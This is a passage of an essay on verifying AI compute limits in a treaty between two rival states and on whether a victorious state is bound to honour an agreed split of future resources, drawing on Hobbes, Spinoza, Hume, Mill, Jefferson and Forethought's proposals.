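Most of these proposals require B to know how much computing power A has and what A is doing with it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically manageable if governments cooperate. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

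Finding hidden chips is the weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would still be unaccounted for.

Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One system for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt facility fits in a shipping container. If a state is actively hiding its chips,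 Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

For known chips, the most ambitious proposal is a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed case, monitors what goes in and out, and can report on or block the chip's work. If someone opens the case, the device disables itself. This would let B check that A had kept to a limit on training without learning anything else about A's models.

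Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty such hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The main methods stood roughly as follows in 2026:

| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible immediately if the host agrees, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Satellites look for data centres | Works for large sites that nobody is hiding |
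| Cloud companies report customers' use of chips | Uses billing records they already keep |
| Software identifies AI training from power use and network traffic | 95% accurate on cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on cheats |
| Chips count their own operations in a tamper-proof way | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG devices enforce limits | Proposed designs |

Some of the missing evidence is starting to appear. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into a real Nvidia chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) works on a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. Both are research projects, far from a system that a government would stake its survival on.

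Time is a bigger problem than space on the chip. One design that Ansari describes would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across an H100 and use less than 1% of its area. But Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become common enough. By that estimate, a programme that began today would finish in five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one type of FlexHEG, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

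Both sides would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side make its own guarantee processor and that every device contain both, so that neither side could hide a weakness that affected the whole system. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every thousand. If A had tampered with 1,000 devices, these inspections would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one.

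In the meantime, inspectors with enough access could replace much of the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise. Inspections are harder politically, because A would have to let foreign officials into its most sensitive buildings. A might agree while it feared B, but once dominant it could ask the inspectors to leave.

Catching A in a breach also does not stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation, and B may have no good response if A is already far ahead. Chips that need a regular licence from both sides are an exception, because B could let A's licences lapse. A could eventually get around this by making chips without the device, but it would need new production lines, and B could react before they were running.

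### When the promise was a mistake

If A and B build a system that neither can switch off, it will also enforce any serious error in the treaty. For example, they might ban a type of biological research because it could produce weapons, then discover that they need it to stop a pandemic.

Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking respect for sovereignty into AI systems could also lock in foolish or malicious principles. It would also make accidents harder to fix, because if A can't alter a system to cheat, A can't alter it to repair it either. Many researchers think people must be able to correct an AI system's goals if it starts to behave dangerously.

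Aarne and Petrie face this problem in designing rules for AI chips. In their basic scheme, the chips accept new rules only if every state in a small group of major states signs them, so A can't rewrite the rules by itself. But any one of those states can block a correction. This could be disastrous if A secretly found a way around the rules, because A could refuse to sign any change and its rivals would remain under restrictions that A had escaped.

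A simpler agreement, in which the chips only report what they are doing, would constrain A less but let B abandon the limits as soon as it caught A cheating. Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable. They would prefer binding rules only if a few hours of cheating could give one side a decisive advantage, which they did not find particularly plausible when they wrote.

Forethought suggests including a clause that cancels a deal if a future AI system that both sides have agreed to trust finds that the deal was unwise given what they knew when they signed. It also suggests limiting the share of their future resources that people can promise away, perhaps to 10%, so that they can't lose everything through one mistake. However, a cap that low would rule out the equal split between A and B and remove most of the insurance that made their deal attractive.

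A dominant A would have a strong reason to use the escape clause. It would claim that the 50–50 split had always been a mistake, much as a state pleading changed circumstances claims that the basis of its treaty has disappeared. If A could influence the judge, it could use the clause to free itself from the agreement. Requiring B's consent would prevent this, and it would still let the two sides lift their ban on biological research, because the ban hurts both. But B would have no reason to correct a mistake that hurt only A, and people outside the two countries would have no vote.

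## Whether the stronger party ought to keep its word

Suppose every safeguard has failed. A has won, no court will hear B's case, and B cannot punish A for keeping everything. A could still hand over half the resources, and some people in its government may think it should.

### The case for paying

A fire insurer collects £500 a year from each of 1,000 homeowners. One house burns down, and the insurer refuses to pay the £300,000 it owes because it would rather keep the money. Almost everyone would call this cheating. The refusal would be no more justified if the owner were now too poor to hire a lawyer.

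The argument for holding A to its promise is that A is in the insurer's position. It has four premises:

1. A and B both agreed to the split, and neither forced or deceived the other.
2. Neither knew who would win, and each accepted that it might be the one that had to pay.
3. A received what it bargained for, which was protection against losing everything.
4. If B had won, A would have expected its half.

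If A objects that it never collected premiums as an insurer would, B can reply that it gave A a matching promise in return, which protected A for as long as the outcome was in doubt.

A might also say that B would have cheated if it had won. This is a serious reply if A has since found B's secret plans to keep everything. A general suspicion of B is a much weaker reason, because A already had it when it signed. Thomas Hobbes makes a similar point in *Leviathan* (1651) against people who think they needn't keep promises to heretics or habitual promise-breakers. He argues that any fault bad enough to cancel an agreement was bad enough to be a reason not to make it.

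### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Philosophers sometimes test whether an arrangement is fair by asking what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which position in society they would occupy. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that people who maximise their expected utility would all choose whatever maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. John Rawls, who made the phrase "veil of ignorance" famous in 1971, thought people would be more cautious and make the worst position as good as possible.

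Both arguments favour an equal split in Forethought's example, where two sides divide 10,000 units and utility is logarithmic. An equal split gives them a combined utility of about 7.4, while a race gives the winner 4 and the loser 0. It also gives each side 5,000 units, and any other split would leave one side with less.

Forethought makes this comparison but calls it imperfect, because A and B are behind only a partial veil. They know roughly how strong they are, and this affects the terms. If A has a 90% chance of winning and the two sides share the surplus equally, A gets about 6,990 units and B about 3,010. At 99%, A gets about 9,560 and B only 440. So a deal that the two sides make at even odds has some claim to be what an impartial person would choose, while a deal made at 99% mostly reflects A's bargaining power. (Philosophers also dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports maximising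 total welfare without some way to compare one person's utility with another's.)

The veil also doesn't protect countries outside the deal, because the United States and China both know that they are not, for example, Kenya. A treaty that divided all future resources between the two might be fair to each and leave everyone else with nothing. Nearly four-fifths of people live in other countries, so someone who really didn't know where she would be born would be unlikely to choose that treaty.

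A's obligation is easier to defend than Rawls's theory in one respect, because A actually made its agreement. Rawls's agreement is imaginary, so people can object that they never made it.

### Hobbes, Spinoza and Hume

Hobbes gives A less freedom to break its word than his line "covenants, without the sword, are but words" suggests. He thinks that when nobody can enforce an agreement and neither side has yet done its part, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, because whoever goes first may end up at an enemy's mercy. But the suspicion must come from something that happened after they agreed, and a dominant A has nothing to fear from B. Hobbes also thinks it is reasonable to keep an agreement once the other side has done its part. B has arguably done so if it kept to the agreed limits and let A pull ahead without attacking.

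Hobbes then imagines a "fool" who asks why anyone should keep a promise if breaking it would make him too powerful to fear other people. This is A's situation. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies, and that allies won't knowingly accept someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. He therefore thinks cheating is unwise even when it succeeds, because the cheater was only lucky to get away with it.

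This answer depends on Hobbes's belief that people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining forces. The answer fails if A has a decisive strategic advantage. Hobbes also makes a stronger argument, that someone who gains a throne by treachery teaches others to take it from him in the same way. A's own generals and AI companies might learn that lesson.

Baruch Spinoza, in *Political Treatise* (1677), is much more favourable to the stronger party. He thinks a state has as much right as it has power. An alliance lasts while hope of gain or fear of loss motivates both sides, and either can leave once that stops. Spinoza denies that leaving is treacherous, because either side would have been free to act as it thought best if it had escaped its fear first. The other state can blame only its own foolishness for trusting an independent power.

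Spinoza accepts that A and B started in the same position but concludes that the winner may leave the treaty, which makes his view the most direct challenge to the case for paying. But his view doesn't fit an insurance agreement. If A and B had both understood that the winner could leave, the treaty would have protected neither of them, and they would have had no reason to sign it. The winner therefore can't claim that both expected the agreement to lapse when payment came due.

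Spinoza is more convincing as an adviser to B. In *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), he calls it foolish to expect someone to keep an agreement forever unless breaking it would do him more harm than good. He also thinks an agreement binds each state more firmly when more states join, because each then has less power to make war on the rest.

David Hume, writing in 1740, thought promises were a human invention that people keep because the practice is useful. He imagines two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither trusts the other enough to go first, and both lose their harvests. Promises solve this because someone who breaks one will not be trusted again. People then come to disapprove of promise-breaking even when it doesn't affect them.

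On Hume's view, A does wrong if it breaks its promise, because it damages a practice that others rely on. He thought the duty to keep promises was weaker between governments than between individuals, though. In a later book, he imagined rational creatures who were too weak to resist humans or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. If B became that weak, Hume's theory might entitle it to A's kindness but not to the half it was promised. This is hard to accept, because B obtained the promise while it was still A's equal, and the promise's whole purpose was to protect whichever side became weak.

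### Mill on treaties with an end date

John Stuart Mill wrote *Treaty Obligations* (1870) after Russia rejected the Black Sea clauses. He thought it dangerous for each state to decide which treaties to observe, but he also thought some treaties should not last forever.

Mill proposed two rules. States should not impose conditions that they can't reasonably expect the other side to keep, such as a limit on one country's fleet that no other country accepts. They should also make treaties only for a fixed number of years, because nobody can rightly bind a nation for longer than people can foresee. Russia had rejected the Black Sea clauses after fourteen years, and Mill guessed that a treaty for twenty or even twenty-five years would have lasted its full term.

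Mill still blamed Russia for breaking the clauses without first trying everything else, and making some sacrifices, to get the other states' consent. But he thought a war to enforce the clauses would be worse than the breach. He said Britain should protest and, if the powers could not agree on a peaceful response, reserve its rights.

The Spectator's *The Peacemongers* attacked the views in Mill's letters on the subject a few days before the essay appeared. It argued that Britain had made a promise to Turkey, and that letting Russia cancel a treaty at will would turn every agreement into a question of force. It also warned that each expiry date might bring a war. The magazine preferred permanent treaties that a state could leave after a year's notice, but acknowledged that a state able to cancel any inconvenient clause could also cancel the one requiring notice.

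Mill's arguments do little to help A. He was defending a defeated country against terms its enemies had imposed, whereas A has won and freely accepted the same terms as B. His preference for agreements that expire after a fixed period could also be disastrous for B. If A and B agreed to share the gains from AI for twenty years, and most of the gains arrived in the twenty-first year, B would have no claim to them.

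Mill's essay suggests a partial solution. He thought that when a treaty expired, the recipient should keep any land and money already handed over. So A could transfer half of its new resources to B every year during the treaty, and B would keep them afterwards.

Mill also excluded some peoples from his community of equal nations. In a passage published as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he denied that the same moral rules applied to "barbarians", who he thought would not reciprocate. A country with superintelligence might be tempted to put everyone else in a similar category.

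### Unequal bargains

A might try to use the good reasons for releasing people from some promises. One is that the bargain was unfair from the start. In early 1813, treaties obliged Prussia and Austria to fight for Napoleon. They had accepted these terms because he could easily have conquered them. He had since lost most of his army in Russia, and they turned against him.

Mill thinks no impartial person blamed them. Hobbes is stricter and holds that promises made out of fear are binding. He thinks a weaker prince must keep a bad peace unless he has a new and just cause for fear. Even a man who promised a thief money for his release must pay it, until the law excuses him. Mill's judgement seems better, because Hobbes's rule would let people gain moral claims by making threats.

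Prussia's excuse for breaking its promise to Napoleon was that he had coerced it into agreeing. Its recovery only gave it the chance to break the promise. A could use the same excuse if B had once threatened to invade unless A accepted 10%, and A had later overtaken B. A doesn't have that excuse if both sides freely chose an equal split. The split also wasn't unfair to A just because A was already the favourite, since a cautious state with an 80% chance of winning still gains from a guaranteed half.

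### Bargains that people don't understand

The law doesn't let children take on debt or sign long employment contracts, partly because they may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought worries that adults making deals about the distant future could be in a similar position. Someone might sell her claim to future resources because she can't imagine wanting more than she has now, and later discover many good uses for them. If AI has made her labour worthless by then, she can't earn back what she gave up.

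Forethought also worries that the rich and well connected will understand these claims before anyone else does. Its example is the sale of Russia's privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Sellers in that position have a good argument for being released from the agreement, because the buyers profited from the sellers' ignorance.

The case is harder when neither party knew what the thing being sold was worth. Suppose a nurse sells her share of a distant star to a shopkeeper for a month's rent. Fifty years later, the share makes him richer than anyone alive today, while she has nothing. He didn't cheat her, and he might have lost his money. But it is hard to believe she really consented to so large a loss. A reasonable judge might let him keep most of the gain but make him support her.

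A's situation isn't comparable to the nurse's. A made its deal only because it didn't know who would win, and half of the gains leaves it far from ruined.

### Promises made by earlier generations

A's leaders might say that their predecessors signed the treaty and they did not. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it during their lives and the dead have no power over it. He calculated that a generation lasts nineteen years and proposed that debts, laws and even constitutions should last no longer. According to a Coursera course on Jefferson, Madison found this wildly impractical, and most later commentators have agreed.

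*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes another objection from Madison, that the living have a right to the earth only in its natural state. If they benefit from improvements made by the dead, he said, they take on an obligation that they can meet only by carrying out the wishes of the dead. A's citizens inherited a country that got through the AI race safely, perhaps because the treaty kept B from attacking. It would be unreasonable for them to keep that inheritance but reject the obligation that came with it.

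B's descendants could have a much stronger complaint if B gave up advanced AI for a share of resources that later became worthless. They would have inherited a burden without any benefit, so Madison's argument would give them no reason to accept it.

Jefferson's principle doesn't entitle A to the asteroids either. Nobody has improved them, so if they belong to the living, they belong to B's people and everyone else as much as to A's.

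Nineteen years might also be a poor limit for a treaty about AI. Jefferson was concerned with whether people had consented, and Mill with how far ahead they could see. These concerns usually suggest similar limits, but they could suggest different ones in an intelligence explosion. If a century of progress took a decade, most people who approved the treaty would still be alive after nineteen years, in a world that had changed as much as it normally would in 190.

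### Promises that would cause great harm

Some promises become wrong to keep. Spinoza gives the example of a man who agrees to guard someone's money and then learns it is stolen. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century writer on international law, thought that breaking a treaty violated natural law. But according to Legal Anthology's *The Law of Nations*, he held that a treaty is invalid if it is unjust or threatens a nation's survival.

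Suppose B's new rulers have started to murder a minority and would use their half of the resources to kill the rest of it. A should clearly not hand the resources over, but that doesn't entitle A to keep them. In Spinoza's example, the man gives the stolen money back to its owners. A could similarly hold B's share in trust for B's people until they had a government that wouldn't use it to kill them.

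A temporary emergency would justify even less. If A needed all 10,000 units to stop a plague, it could use B's half but would have to give it back later, much as someone who takes a neighbour's boat to save a drowning child still has to return it.

Spinoza also makes the much broader claim that rulers should not keep promises that injure their own country, because they have a more solemn duty to their subjects. Almost any payment to B would count as an injury in this sense, since A's citizens could use the money. But a duty to one group doesn't usually justify taking what belongs to another. A guardian's duty to a child, for example, doesn't entitle him to rob the neighbours to pay for the child's education.

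If A compares harms, the comparison favours B. On Forethought's logarithmic scale, A would gain about 0.3 in utility by keeping everything, and B would lose about 3.7.

### Forethought's safeguards

Despite these worries, Forethought would gradually allow the most promising early deals, with safeguards.

One safeguard is to let people make a deal only if they can show that they understand the stakes. Such a test might have protected many of the Russians who sold their vouchers. But people already disagree about how much understanding to require for euthanasia or organ donation, and a strict test would exclude many who wanted to take part. It is also hard to imagine who would have the authority to bar a president who failed it.

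Another option is a **cap** on how much of their future resources people can promise away, or on how much anyone can own. If Russians could have sold only a tenth of each voucher, they would have kept most of their share of the national wealth. But a family that needed food during hyperinflation would have had less money to buy it.

Forethought also suggests **voiding rules**, which would let someone cancel a deal later. Courts can already cancel contracts for duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but usually not for bad judgement alone. Under the broader rules, a judge could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what the parties could have known when they made it. Forethought hopes that society will be wiser by then and that AI will help judges to be fair.

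Tests and caps apply when A and B sign, while they are still roughly equal, but voiding rules apply later, so a dominant A could misuse them as it could an escape clause in the treaty. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often dishonoured their deals.

### Who would apply the voiding rules?

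Forethought leaves this question open. Hobbes thought nobody is fit to judge his own case, which rules out A's courts. He also rejected any judge who would gain more from one side's victory than the other's, since he counted that gain as a bribe even if the judge couldn't avoid it. This would be a serious problem once A was dominant, because almost every country, company and official would have something to gain by pleasing it.

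The Spectator suggested letting a weak, neutral country interpret each treaty. A weak country has little to gain from power politics, but it would struggle to resist A.

An AI judge might be more impartial if A and B chose it together. They could select a model when they signed and each keep a copy, so that neither could secretly change it. But that model would be no wiser than the AI available at the time, and Forethought wants later judges partly because they should know more. A more advanced model would probably come from A's own companies, so a neutral judge would become harder to find the longer the parties waited.

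The parties could reduce this problem by hiding the result from the judge. Under a voiding rule, the judge decides only whether the deal was reasonable given what people knew at the start, and doesn't need to know who won. The parties could remove their names from the documents and leave out everything written after they signed. They should also schedule the review in advance, since otherwise the judge could guess that the side requesting it was the one that now had to pay. Ideally, the review would take place within a year or two, before either side had pulled far ahead.

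Alternatively, they could let only the poorer party invoke the rule. Unlike a rule requiring both sides' consent, this would let B get out of a ruinous promise even if A objected. This would sometimes be unfair to A, which might have made a real mistake. But A would be rich enough to bear the loss, and these safeguards are mainly meant to protect people from losses they can't recover from.

A could ignore the judge. But its leaders might disagree about whether to pay, and a ruling that the bargain was fair would help those who wanted to.
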